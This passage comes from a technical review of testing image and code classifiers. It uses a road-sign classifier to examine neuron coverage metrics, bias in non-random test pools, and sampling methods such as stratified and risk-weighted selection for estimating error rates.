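The correlation also depended on the attack. With a simpler attack that does not minimize the change to the image, strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.73 on the small photographs, compared with 0.14 in the table. High strong activation coverage may therefore be a sign that the images are strange, even if the network classifies them correctly.

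Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that Chen and colleagues tried it only in one small experiment, with 200 test sets, one network and one attack. Its correlation with the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of them. This experiment is too narrow to show that the pattern holds generally, but it doesn't support the idea that a stricter criterion solves the problem.

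Other studies used different definitions of failure and reached similar conclusions. Dong and colleagues found limited correlation between coverage and how well networks withstand small changes to their inputs (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). In *DeepGD* (2024), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues used a definition closer to what an engineer would want to repair. They grouped misclassified images by similarity and counted each group as one fault, so 50 misread photographs of similar wet signs would count once. Methods that select inputs by coverage also did poorly by this measure.

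Earlier work found that a coverage-driven search exposed fewer defects than a gradient-based search, which calculates the change to an input that most increases the network's error. However, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that retraining a network on the inputs from the gradient-based search did not repair the defects found by the coverage-driven search. The two searches therefore seem to find different errors, so a tester who only wants failures might use both.

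### Measuring layers and decision paths

Yuan and colleagues responded to these results by measuring whole layers. They record how widely each neuron's output varies, and how far each pair of neurons in a layer rises and falls together, which statisticians call covariance. For a layer of m neurons, their measure is

(1/m²) × ∑ |cov(i, j)|,

summed over every pair of neurons i and j, including each neuron with itself. The total for the network adds up the layers. In the small network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) give a sum of 4 for neurons A, B and C, so the first hidden layer scores 4/9, or 0.44. There is no threshold to choose.

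An experiment compared the new measure with k-multisection coverage on a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. One test set had 17,500 real reviews, and another had the same number of texts made by shuffling the words of only 100 reviews. The real reviews raised k-multisection coverage, with 100 sections, by 1.9 percentage points over the training data, and the shuffled ones raised it by 3.0 points, so the less varied set scored higher. The new measure gave about 1,280 for the real reviews and 11 for the shuffled ones.

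This is a clear improvement, although telling real reviews from scrambled ones is not a hard test. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from a score of 1,280 whether they have done enough. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage values are hard to interpret.

Xie and colleagues use an interpretation technique to decide which neurons matter. The technique divides the network's score for its chosen answer among the neurons in the layer before the output according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form a *critical decision path*. Xie and colleagues group the paths of the training examples within each class, merge each group into one typical path, and measure how much the paths of the test inputs differ from these typical ones.

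When Xie and colleagues blocked the neurons on an input's path, the network's answer changed in 98.9% of cases on average. Path coverage also distinguished between test sets of the same size with different numbers of natural errors, which the earlier measures had failed to do. It is therefore the most promising of these measures for ordinary inputs, at least on the four datasets in the study. They call it "interpretable" because an interpretation technique picks out the neurons, but the path is still a list of neurons, and a photographer could not tell from an uncovered path what to photograph.

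*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers from a search that ran up to April 2025. It still lists as open challenges the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing, and whether the methods work for other tasks and models.

### Features that people can name

Coverage is more useful if a person can act on a gap. Mani and colleagues came close to this by using the features in a network's last layer. For each class, they count the test images near the centre of the class and those near its boundary, where the network is unsure. They also count the images near the boundary between each pair of classes. If no test photograph lies near the boundary between the 30 and 80 speed limit signs, the tester knows what to look for. Twenty kinds of sign make 190 pairs, so even one image per pair would almost use up the budget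 of 200.

Mani and colleagues found that some networks had high accuracy on standard test sets, but their accuracy fell by more than 70% on sets balanced in this way. They consider accuracy on a balanced set more trustworthy, but it is a poor estimate of performance in use if the system rarely encounters images near a boundary.

Interpretability researchers have developed another source of nameable features, the *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that converts a layer's activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. People can describe many of these features in a few words, including features from language models. A tester could list the features that no test input activates, then look for inputs that activate them. But the descriptions can be wrong. A feature labelled "sticker" might respond to any white patch, so a photograph of snow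 on a sign would appear to cover stickers. Activating a feature once also has the same weakness as activating a neuron once. A convincing evaluation would have to check whether test sets that cover more features expose more ordinary failures than other test sets of the same size.

### Features the network never learned

A more basic objection is that coverage based on a model's own features cannot reveal features it failed to learn. Suppose the small network also receives a third number, z, but training has set all of z's weights to zero. The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 100) then produce the same activity in every neuron. Every measure described here would count the second input as a repeat of the first, even if z determined the correct answer.

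The road-sign classifier could have such a blind spot. In Germany, a sign that ends a speed limit shows the number in grey with diagonal lines through it. If the classifier had learned to read the number but not the lines, a photograph of this sign could produce nearly the same activity as one of an ordinary speed limit sign. The classifier would get the sign wrong, but the photograph would have a low surprise score and add little coverage, so the tester would probably not label it.

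Such a complete blind spot is an extreme case. A network often responds unusually to an unfamiliar input even if it has no feature for what is new, and surprise scores can detect this. But Chen and colleagues found that on ImageNet, adversarial inputs often had scores close to those of ordinary ones, so the network's activity is not a reliable warning.

Testers can reduce the problem by using a different network to describe the inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues use features from a separate network, trained on more than 14 million photographs, to measure how varied a set of images is. That network may well respond to diagonal lines, although it will miss other features. *DeepXplore* searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. This can expose a feature that one network has learned and another has not, but if no training photograph showed an end-of-speed-limit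 sign, all the networks might make the same mistake.

The objection does not apply to features that a network has learned but should not use. Usman and colleagues' study included a digit classifier trained on poisoned data, which had been altered to make the network fail on certain inputs. It correctly classified 98.6% of the standard test images but only 10.4% of the poisoned ones. Neurons that respond mainly to the poison might stay inactive on the standard images, and low coverage would then be a useful clue.

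So far, interpretability has mostly helped testers look for failures. They can use it to find inputs that produce unusual activity, and sometimes a cue that the network should not be using. It has not yet produced homogeneous classes of inputs, so Felderer and Ramler are right that testers do not understand these networks well enough to choose representative inputs by their internal activity. The coverage measures also count a kind of activity once, whether one photograph in the pool produces it or 10,000 do.

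## Collecting a pool of real inputs

The tester has to use the pool to estimate how common each kind of input is on the road, and can pick only photographs that are in it. Suppose the company recorded its 100,000 photographs between April and October, but 5% of the photographs its cars take in a full year show signs caked with winter road salt. No rule for choosing 200 photographs from the pool can pick one of those, and weighting cannot make up for their absence, just as it could not make up for the missing daytime photographs in an all-night sample.

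If the classifier misreads a share e of the salty signs and 3.8% of everything else, its true error rate is

0.95 × 3.8% + 0.05 × e,

which is 3.6% if it reads every salty sign correctly and 8.6% if it reads none of them. Labelling all 100,000 photographs would not narrow that range at all.

### Where the photographs come from

The web is the cheapest source. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) checked 12 image collections that researchers often use to test whether a model copes with new tasks. All 12 came from the web, often through keyword searches. The web offers a lot of variety, but it includes only pictures that someone uploaded. People also tend to photograph road signs because they are funny, foreign or broken, and they usually take these photos while standing still rather than from a moving car.

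Cleaning up the search results adds its own bias. ImageNet consists of web images that paid online workers looked at and confirmed as showing the named object. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) compared it with a recreation whose images they chose by caption alone. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the recreation. They attribute this to filtering by looking at the images, which favours stereotypical, overly simple examples. Captions reveal too little about the pictures to allow the same preference. A tester who discards "unclear" photographs of signs would introduce the same bias as ImageNet's workers.

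A company that makes its own recordings can use the right camera on the right roads, but the pool then reflects the hours its drivers work. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists similar biases, including a preference for sunny scenes, a narrow choice of places, and volunteers who differ from the population in where they live and how much they earn. Some datasets are designed to counter such biases. BDD100K, for example, has driving videos from four locations in many kinds of weather. This improves coverage but does not make each kind of weather as common in the dataset as it is on the road.

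Logs from cars in use come closest to the target population because they have the right camera and the current mix of roads, weather and drivers. However, they exist only once a version of the system is on the road, and they cover only its current customers. The rule for saving photographs can also bias the log. If cars upload a photograph only when the driver brakes hard, the log will have too many difficult scenes. If they upload one only when the classifier reports a sign, the log will have no record of the signs the classifier missed.

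Delseny and colleagues suggest using the *rarefaction curve* from ecology to decide when to stop collecting. Ecologists plot the number of species found against the sampling effort and keep sampling until the curve levels off. A tester could do the same with combinations of conditions. But a curve based on only summer drives would also level off, so a flat curve shows only that more sampling from the same source would add little.

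### Quota samples and probability samples

In a *probability sample*, a random procedure selects the inputs, and every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A simple random sample is the most basic example. In a *quota sample*, the collector divides the population into groups, decides how many inputs to take from each, and fills the quotas with whatever is readily available. For example, an interviewer who needs 50 women under 40 might take the first 50 who are willing to talk.

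Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets are quota samples. Their makers fix a list of classes, usually decide how many images each should have, and fill the classes from search engines or with a camera. Quota samples give reliable estimates only under four assumptions, which look like this for road signs:

- The variables that define the groups, such as light and weather, account for how likely a photograph is to enter the pool.
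- Selection within each group is close to random.
- A reliable outside source gives the true size of each group.
- The classifier does about as well on photographs that could never have entered the pool as on those that could.

Traffic counts and weather records could be used to estimate group sizes fairly well for German motorways. The other assumptions are much harder to defend, and the last is about photographs that nobody has. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that a representative image test set is implausible in many domains.

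Experience with surveys of people supports random sampling. Neyman's 1934 paper showed that a hand-picked sample of Italian localities gave poor results for the characteristics its makers had not controlled. Some early comparisons found that quota and random samples nearly agreed, but many people had refused to answer the random surveys, which made those surveys a poor standard. Later studies found that the two kinds of sample differed more when the random survey had a higher response rate.

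Collecting more photographs in the same way does not remove the bias. Suppose a photograph the classifier would misclassify is half as likely to enter the pool as one it would classify correctly, perhaps because drivers stay home in bad weather. If the true error rate is 3.8%, the pool's error rate will be about 1.9%, whether the pool has ten thousand photographs or ten billion.

Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception where someone can record everything that a data-generating process produces. Their example is every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, that collection can serve as a random sample of the hospital's X-rays. Using it for other hospitals in the area also requires assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution, and each such extension adds another assumption that could fail.

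The exception probably applies more widely than they suggest. They consider random samples generally impossible because nobody can list every possible image, but a tester only has to list the occasions on which a camera will take one. The road-sign company could draw motorway sections and hours at random, in proportion to traffic, and send a car to each. Once its cars are on sale, it could have each of them save a photograph at random moments. Both plans would be expensive and imperfect; some owners, for example, would refuse to share data. But the company would know the sampling probabilities, which it never does with a web search.

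### What a large biased pool is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error of any sample average, random or not. For the road-sign classifier, it gives the difference between the error rate in the pool and the error rate in the whole population:

difference = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- ρ, the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation across the population between being in the pool and being misread. It is negative if the pool has too few difficult photographs.
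- f is the share of the population that is in the pool.
- σ is the standard deviation of the results, √(p(1 − p)) for an error rate p.

The formula requires no assumptions. The difference between the two rates equals the covariance between being in the pool and being misread, divided by f. Writing that covariance as ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ gives the formula.

Suppose the pool has 1 million of the 100 million photographs the cars will take, so f is 0.01 and √((1 − f)/f) is 9.95. If the true error rate is 3.8%, σ is 0.19. If ρ is −0.005, the difference is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.19, or about −0.95 percentage points, so the tester would measure an error rate of 2.85% even after labelling the entire pool.

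A simple random sample of n photographs has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting this equal to the size of the difference gives the number of random photographs that would be as accurate:

n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.0101 / 0.000025 ≈ 404.

A million photographs therefore give an estimate only about as accurate as 400 random ones would. The usual 95% margin of error for a million results is only about 0.03 percentage points, so the tester would confidently report 2.85% and be wrong by 30 times that margin. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

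Random sampling keeps the correlation ρ near 1/√N for a population of size N, and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes this as the formal sense in which random selection improves data quality. For 100 million photographs, 1/√N is 0.0001. A correlation of 0.005 is therefore about 50 times what random sampling would produce, even though it would be negligible in most research.

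Meng took the value from polling before the 2016 US presidential election, where he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are also worth about 400 random ones. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applied the formula to surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, and Goldman and Tsotsos cite one with 250,000 respondents that was worth a random sample of ten. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on the 2024 election, derives that if f and ρ stay the same, a sample four times as large misses the truth by twice as many standard errors.

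Nobody can calculate ρ from the pool alone, because it depends on photographs missing from the pool. Pollsters can calculate it once they have the election result. The road-sign tester could label a random sample of photographs from cars in use and compare its error rate with the pool's, but 200 labels give a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, too wide to detect a bias of one point.

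Goldman and Tsotsos misapply the formula when they argue that a tester would have to sample at least half of all possible images to get within five percentage points. They set the correlation ρ at 0.1 for a sample of half the population, but ρ cannot be that large when the sample is a tiny part of the population. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, Meng's limits keep ρ below about 0.000003 when half of the answers are wrong. A small hand-picked set can therefore be accurate, but the tester cannot show that it is, and adding images does not help.

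### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether carefully repeating a collection procedure gives the same results. They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images by following the original method as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, images from a similar period, and the same instructions to workers. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

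Chance could not explain the drop in accuracy, since a test set of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Overfitting could not explain it either. Researchers had been tuning models against the original test set for years, but the newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones, when overfitting should have made them lose the most. The remaining explanation was the images themselves, so Recht and colleagues built two further test sets from the same candidates, changing only the rule for keeping an image.

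| Rule for keeping an image | Average share of workers who picked it | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from the same site, and the researchers removed wrong labels by hand. Yet changing the selection rule alone changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the neural networks that followed AlexNet.

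*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains most of the original drop. The matching step was meant to keep the difficulty equal, but it relied on about ten workers per image, so an unclear image sometimes got a high score by luck. The new candidates included more unclear images than ImageNet did, so more of them got in this way, which made the new test set harder. When 40 workers judged each image, they picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the supposedly matched ones 80.7%. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

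But the ranking of the models barely changed. This is the best evidence against dismissing non-random test sets, as Goldman and Tsotsos come close to doing. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further and built a dataset with entirely different classes and no human labelling. They retrained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the order was identical. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) conclude in their review, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, that ImageNet supports inferences about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

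Rankings are less dependable when the new images do not come from the web. Fang and colleagues adapted 19 models to six practical tasks, including spotting eye disease and identifying animals from wildlife cameras. Among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, each extra point on ImageNet went with a gain of less than 0.05 points on four of the six tasks. On several tasks, changes such as more varied training images still improved results, so the models had not reached their limit. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data.

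A benchmark can rank models wrongly if its mix of easy and hard questions differs from the intended one. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) examined 25 popular benchmarks and found that such mismatches were common. Two models can score about the same on a benchmark full of easy questions but differ widely on hard ones. The road-sign company should therefore use photographs from its own cameras, not web images, to choose between two good classifiers and to support any claim about the error rate.

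### What a perfect random sample can prove

Even a properly random sample of 200 inputs will contain few examples of rare conditions. A condition that occurs in 1% of inputs has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of not appearing in the sample at all. On average it will appear twice, which is not enough to learn how the classifier handles it.

Even if a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate θ at which the chance of n passes in a row, (1 − θ)ⁿ, falls to 5%.

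| Random tests, all passed | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

If one test fails, the number of tests needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000. The tests also have to be independent, and repeated photographs of the same sign are not.

The road-sign classifier misreads 3.8% of photographs, so it would almost never pass 200 random tests in a row. The bound is useful for particular dangerous mistakes, such as reading a stop sign as a motorway sign. Goldman and Tsotsos list the failure rates that various industries accept. For safety equipment that operates only occasionally, the strictest level in a widely used standard is 1 failure in 10,000 uses. For road vehicles, they give 1 failure in 100 million hours of driving. Demonstrating that by driving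 alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years for 10,000 cars running day and night. That target is for the whole vehicle. The classifier can be wrong more often because other parts of the car may catch a misread sign, but how much more often depends on the rest of the car and can't be determined from a sample of photographs.

Because of these limits, Goldman and Tsotsos recommend that evaluation focus on how a model reaches its decisions, and that nobody use a model for safety-critical work until people understand how it does so. This position is consistent, but the methods for looking inside a network cannot yet provide that understanding, so in practice it amounts to advice not to use neural networks for such work.

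### When the pool goes out of date

A pool that matched the road when the company recorded it will gradually stop matching. When Recht and colleagues collected new images for ImageNet, they restricted them to the period of the original dataset because classes such as mobile phones had changed so much in a decade. A company testing a product instead has to keep its pool up to date.

A shift in proportions is the easiest change to handle, because the tester can reweight the old results. For example, if night photographs rise from 10% to 30% of the total in December, the overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4%. New kinds of input, such as a redesigned sign or a different camera, need new photographs and labels. A change in traffic rules can make an old label wrong even though the photograph has not changed.

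Monitoring can detect some of this without labels. The company can compare the share of night or rain photographs from its cars with the share in the pool. If the true share of night photographs is 10%, a random sample of 2,000 photographs will nearly always contain between 8.5% and 11.5%, so 14% would be a clear sign of change. For conditions that nobody listed, Sahu and Carlan recommend a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks each input during use and flags those unlike the data the developers had. They would stop the classifier from handling flagged inputs. They would use inputs that pass the monitor but still cause failures to measure the remaining risk and to help build the next test set.

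Such monitors have weaknesses. Goldman and Tsotsos note that a car on a motorway cannot switch off its vision system whenever a scene looks unfamiliar, and that developers evaluate the monitors on test sets with the usual biases. A monitor that checks only inputs will also miss a familiar-looking photograph whose correct answer has changed.

Only fresh labels can show directly that the error rate has risen. Suppose that every month the tester labels 200 random photographs from cars in use. At an error rate of 3.8%, the system will get about eight wrong. An alarm set at 14 errors would go off by chance in about 2% of months, and if the error rate doubled, it would go off in about two months out of three. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for a long time, and even this check would use up the tester's whole labelling budget every month.

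## Choosing which inputs to label

With 200 random labels a month, the tester finds about eight failures and gets a rough estimate of the error rate. To learn more from the same number of labels, the tester can run the classifier on all 100,000 photographs in the pool, which takes little compute, and label more of the ones it classifies with low confidence. The error-rate calculation then has to correct for the oversampling of these photographs.

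### Three sampling designs

In a simple random sample, the estimated error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of labels. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 1.35 percentage points for an error rate of 3.8% and 200 labels. Drawing without replacement, so that no photograph appears twice, multiplies this by √((N − n)/(N − 1)) for a pool of N inputs. The factor hardly matters for 100,000 photographs, but drawing 200 inputs from a pool of 1,255 lowers the standard error by about 8%.

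In a stratified sample, the tester divides the pool into groups called strata, draws at random within each, and weights the results by the groups' shares of the pool, Wₕ:

estimate = ∑ Wₕ p̂ₕ, with standard error √(∑ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ).

Neyman's allocation of 152 daytime and 48 night photographs is as precise as a simple random sample of about 265.

The third design gives every photograph a *risk score*, which should be higher if the classifier is more likely to misread it, and draws photographs with probabilities πᵢ proportional to their scores. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator corrects for the unequal chances by dividing by them:

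estimate = (1/n) × ∑ zᵢ/(N πᵢ),

where zᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose night photographs have a score of 10 and daytime ones a score of 1. The scores add up to 190,000, so each night failure counts as 0.19 of a failure and each daytime failure as 1.9. On average, 200 draws produce about 21 night failures and 1.9 daytime ones, which gives (21 × 0.19 + 1.9 × 1.9)/200, or 3.8%.

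| How the tester spends 200 labels | Failures to expect | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 7.6 | 1.35 points |
| 180 day, 20 night | 7.6 | 1.30 |
| 152 day, 48 night (Neyman) | 12.6 | 1.17 |
| 100 day, 100 night | 22 | 1.32 |
| In proportion to the risk scores | 23 | 1.35 |
| 20 day, 180 night | 36 | 2.83 |

The even split finds nearly three times as many failures as a random sample and is no less precise. In the last row, the preference is too strong, because 20 daytime photographs have to represent nine-tenths of the pool.

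A poor guess at the error rates makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the correction uses only the groups' shares or the selection probabilities, which the tester knows.

### Scores from the classifier's output

Most image classifiers produce a probability for each class. Suppose the road-sign classifier gives a photograph 60% for a 30 limit, 30% for an 80 limit and 10% for a 50 limit. Four common scores summarise how unsure it is:

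- *Confidence* is the highest probability, here 0.6. One minus the confidence serves as a risk score.
- *Margin* is the gap between the two highest probabilities, here 0.3. A small margin means high risk.
- *Entropy* is −∑ pᵢ ln pᵢ, here 0.90.
- *DeepGini* is 1 − ∑ pᵢ², here 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54.

DeepGini is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities differ. It is 0 when the classifier is certain and 0.95 when it spreads its probability evenly over 20 kinds of sign. With two classes, all four scores rank the inputs in the same order, so a tester who labels the riskiest 200 will label the same inputs whichever score they use.

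These scores work only if the classifier tends to be less confident on the inputs it gets wrong. In Guerriero and colleagues' comparison of three image datasets, a digit classifier with 99% accuracy rarely failed when its confidence was above 0.7, but a classifier of photographs in 100 classes often failed even when highly confident. Surprise adequacy, which compares the classifier's internal activity on an input with its activity on the training data, can catch some of these confident mistakes.

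Confident mistakes also make the weighted estimate less reliable. Suppose the average risk score is 0.05 and the tester draws a photograph with a score of 0.001, which the classifier labeled with 99.9% confidence. Its chance of selection was a fiftieth of the average, so if the label is wrong, it counts as 50 failures and, in a sample of 200, adds 25 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Most samples contain no such photograph and give an estimate that is slightly too low, while a few give one that is far too high. The estimates are right on average, but a tester who draws only one sample may still get a misleading one.

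One remedy is to make a fifth of the draws uniformly at random. Every photograph then has at least a fifth of the average chance of being drawn, so one failure can add at most 2.5 points to the estimate. Another is the *Hájek estimator*, which divides the sum of the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It introduces a small bias but usually varies less, and it cannot exceed 100%.

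### From cross-entropy sampling to DeepSample

Early methods for neural networks tried to make a small sample resemble the pool more closely than a random one would. In the usual set-up, cross-entropy sampling starts with 30 random inputs and adds five at a time. At each step it compares 300 random groups of five and adds the one that brings the distribution of activity in the network's last hidden layer closest to that of the whole pool. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, which introduced the method, reports that it needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. PACE, published in 2020, divides the inputs into clusters and picks representative ones from each.

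If failures are rare in the pool, they are also rare in a sample that resembles it. When Guerriero and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was wrong about 1% of the time, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no failures, which made the classifier look perfectly accurate. They designed DeepEST to avoid this by favouring inputs the model is likely to get wrong. It draws the first input at random, then makes 20% of its draws at random and 80% in proportion to risk weights, which take effect once the sample contains an input with a high enough risk score.

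*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on 11 networks, with budgets of 50 to 800 labels. With 200 labels and confidence as the score, sampling in proportion to risk exposed about 70 failures on digits, compared with 15 for random sampling. Most methods estimated accuracy about equally well. A stratified design with Neyman allocation ranked among the best three in 22 of 24 comparisons, and simple random sampling did so in 12. Cross-entropy sampling did so in only four, all on models that predict a steering angle, so its saving of half the labels may not hold in general.

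A two-stage method often gave the worst estimates. It first picks a group according to the group's total risk, then picks an input at random from that group. Guerriero and colleagues traced its errors to failures with misleading scores, such as mistakes the model made with high confidence, which caused sudden jumps in the estimate.

### Fifteen metrics on images, text and apps

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods on 13 networks in 30 settings, some with ordinary test data and others with data that were half altered or from another source. Ten methods worked in every setting. The other five needed class probabilities, so they worked only in the 22 classification settings. With four budgets, there were 1,640 scenarios (10 × 30 × 4 + 5 × 22 × 4).

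The table shows results for a small digit classifier with 94.9% accuracy, averaged over budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels.

| Method | Failures found | Groups of similar failures | Error of the raw accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | 1.5 | 0.75 points |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 7 | 1.75 | 3.2 |
| DeepEST | 38 | 7 | 26 |
| Distance-based surprise | 45 | 7.5 | 32 |
| DeepGini | 69 | 12.75 | 52 |

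DeepGini found ten times as many failures as random selection, but its estimate of accuracy was far too low. It found 69 failures with an average budget of 125 labels, which gives an error rate of 55% when the true rate is 5%. Random selection's estimate was off by only 0.75 percentage points, which was somewhat lucky. At that error rate and with those budgets, random samples should be off by about 1.7 points on average.

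The figure for DeepEST is misleading because Zhang and colleagues used the raw error rate instead of the method's estimator, which corrects for favouring likely failures. DeepEST found 38 failures in 125 labels, a raw error rate of 30%. That is 25 points too high and accounts for nearly the whole error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepEST estimates accuracy very poorly in classification, where it missed by 22.7 points on average, but that result is mostly due to leaving out the correction.

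The comparison is fairer to cross-entropy sampling, which uses the plain average by design. Cross-entropy sampling missed by 5.1 points on average over all 30 settings, PACE by 3.3 and random selection by 1.9. Two methods that select varied inputs missed by 2.2 points each, close to random selection. Zhang and colleagues repeated the methods that involve chance only three times, so a difference of 0.3 points is weak evidence that random selection is better.

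A selection method can find many failures that are similar to one another. On one model that classifies film reviews, distance-based surprise found 123 failures that fell into only two groups of similar failures, while the 21 found by random selection fell into four. To check that such groups correspond to separate faults, the researchers retrained networks on 85% of the failures in one group. On digit images, accuracy on the rest of that group rose by an average of 67 percentage points, compared with 21 on other groups. This supports counting groups, although they tested only three groups per dataset. Aghababaeyan and colleagues designed their selection method, DeepGD, to avoid such repetition. It searches for a set of inputs with high DeepGini scores whose image features also differ from one another. Across their experiments, it revealed up to 4 percentage points more faults than the next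 best method.

The best method for one purpose may be the worst for another. Retraining on the inputs with the highest surprise scores lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average in the classification settings, while retraining on inputs that Zhang and colleagues chose by k-multisection coverage raised it by 4.4 points. Neuron coverage was poor at finding failures in classifiers but found the most in models that predict a steering angle, about 66 compared with 38 for random selection. However, these counts are averages over 11 definitions of failure, and the loosest definition counted any deviation from the correct angle.

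Computing time is seldom a reason to choose a worse method. Selecting 200 inputs in all the settings for one dataset took an average of 52 seconds with DeepGini and about ten minutes with distance-based surprise. Labelling 200 photographs at ten seconds each would take a person over half an hour.

### Thirteen strategies on code models

Asgari and colleagues tested whether the findings from images hold for language models that classify code. Each of the 17 models, adapted from 12 base models, performed one of three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, finding security holes, or recognising technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). The researchers combined 12 selection strategies with seven risk scores, added simple random sampling, and ran each method 30 times on each model, for a total of 43,350 experiments per budget.

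The table gives results for 200 labels, with confidence as the risk score. Each cell shows the typical error of the corrected accuracy estimate, in percentage points, followed by the number of failures found.

| Strategy | Same function | Technical debt | Security holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2.5 / 41 | 3.4 / 80 | 3.4 / 77 |
| Strata by k-centre | 1.9 / 42 | 2.8 / 80 | 3.1 / 76 |
| Strata by D² | 2.4 / 42 | 3.2 / 80 | 3.2 / 77 |
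| Strata with Neyman allocation | 4.7 / 51 | 4.4 / 92 | 4.1 / 79 |
| In proportion to risk | 2.6 / 44 | 3.2 / 89 | 3.7 / 83 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 / 76 | 8.2 / 102 | 8.5 / 95 |

Two stratified designs gave the best estimates, but neither found more failures than random sampling. Both choose centres spread over the range of risk scores, assign each input to the nearest centre, and sample inputs at random within the resulting groups. The k-centre version always picks the score furthest from the existing centres as the next centre, while the D² version picks it partly at random.

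Their advantage is small, at 0.1 to 0.6 points, but matching it by random sampling alone would take many extra labels. Cutting the error from 3.4 to 3.1 points would take about 240 labels instead of 200, and cutting it from 2.5 to 1.9 would take nearly 350. The difference on any one task could be due to chance, since each result comes from only 30 repetitions per model. The two designs also ranked first when Asgari and colleagues combined all tasks, models and budgets, which is stronger evidence.

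Neyman allocation had been among the best methods on images, but here it did worse than random sampling when the score was confidence. This is probably because Neyman's rule depends on how much the failures vary within each group, which nobody knows before labelling, so both studies used the variation in the scores instead. If a classifier is between 99% and 100% confident on most inputs, the scores in their group hardly vary and the group gets few labels, even if it is large and contains many confident mistakes. With distance-based surprise as the score, Neyman allocation had errors of 1.9, 2.2 and 2.9 points, lower than random sampling's on every task.

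Some of the poor results may be due to the implementation. PPS-systematic and pivotal sampling, two strategies which the table omits, should give each input nearly the same chance of selection if they use the same scores, so they should find the same number of failures on average. On security holes, with confidence as the score, PPS-systematic sampling found 89 failures and pivotal sampling found 60, fewer than random sampling did. Pivotal sampling also had an estimation error of 28 points. Until somebody explains the difference, these results are weak evidence against pivotal sampling.

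The strategy that found the most failures varied by task. MCUCB, using distance-based surprise, found the most for technical debt (126), and DeepEST found the most for security holes (95). The gains over random sampling were much smaller than on digits because most of the code models were wrong on a quarter to a half of all inputs, so even a random sample contained many failures. Such strategies help most when failures are rare, as they are for the road-sign classifier.

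### Benchmark data in place of real use

All these experiments use benchmark data as the pool, because calculating the true accuracy requires a label for every input and data from real use is rarely fully labelled. The results therefore show how well a sample represents a benchmark. Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that data from real use may be distributed differently and that some benchmark labels may be wrong.

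Zhang and colleagues included blurred, adversarial and newer data, and the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. This is reassuring, but a pool in which exactly half the inputs are altered is artificial. A camera fault might affect only 2% of photographs, and a method could miss all of them without doing badly in these experiments.

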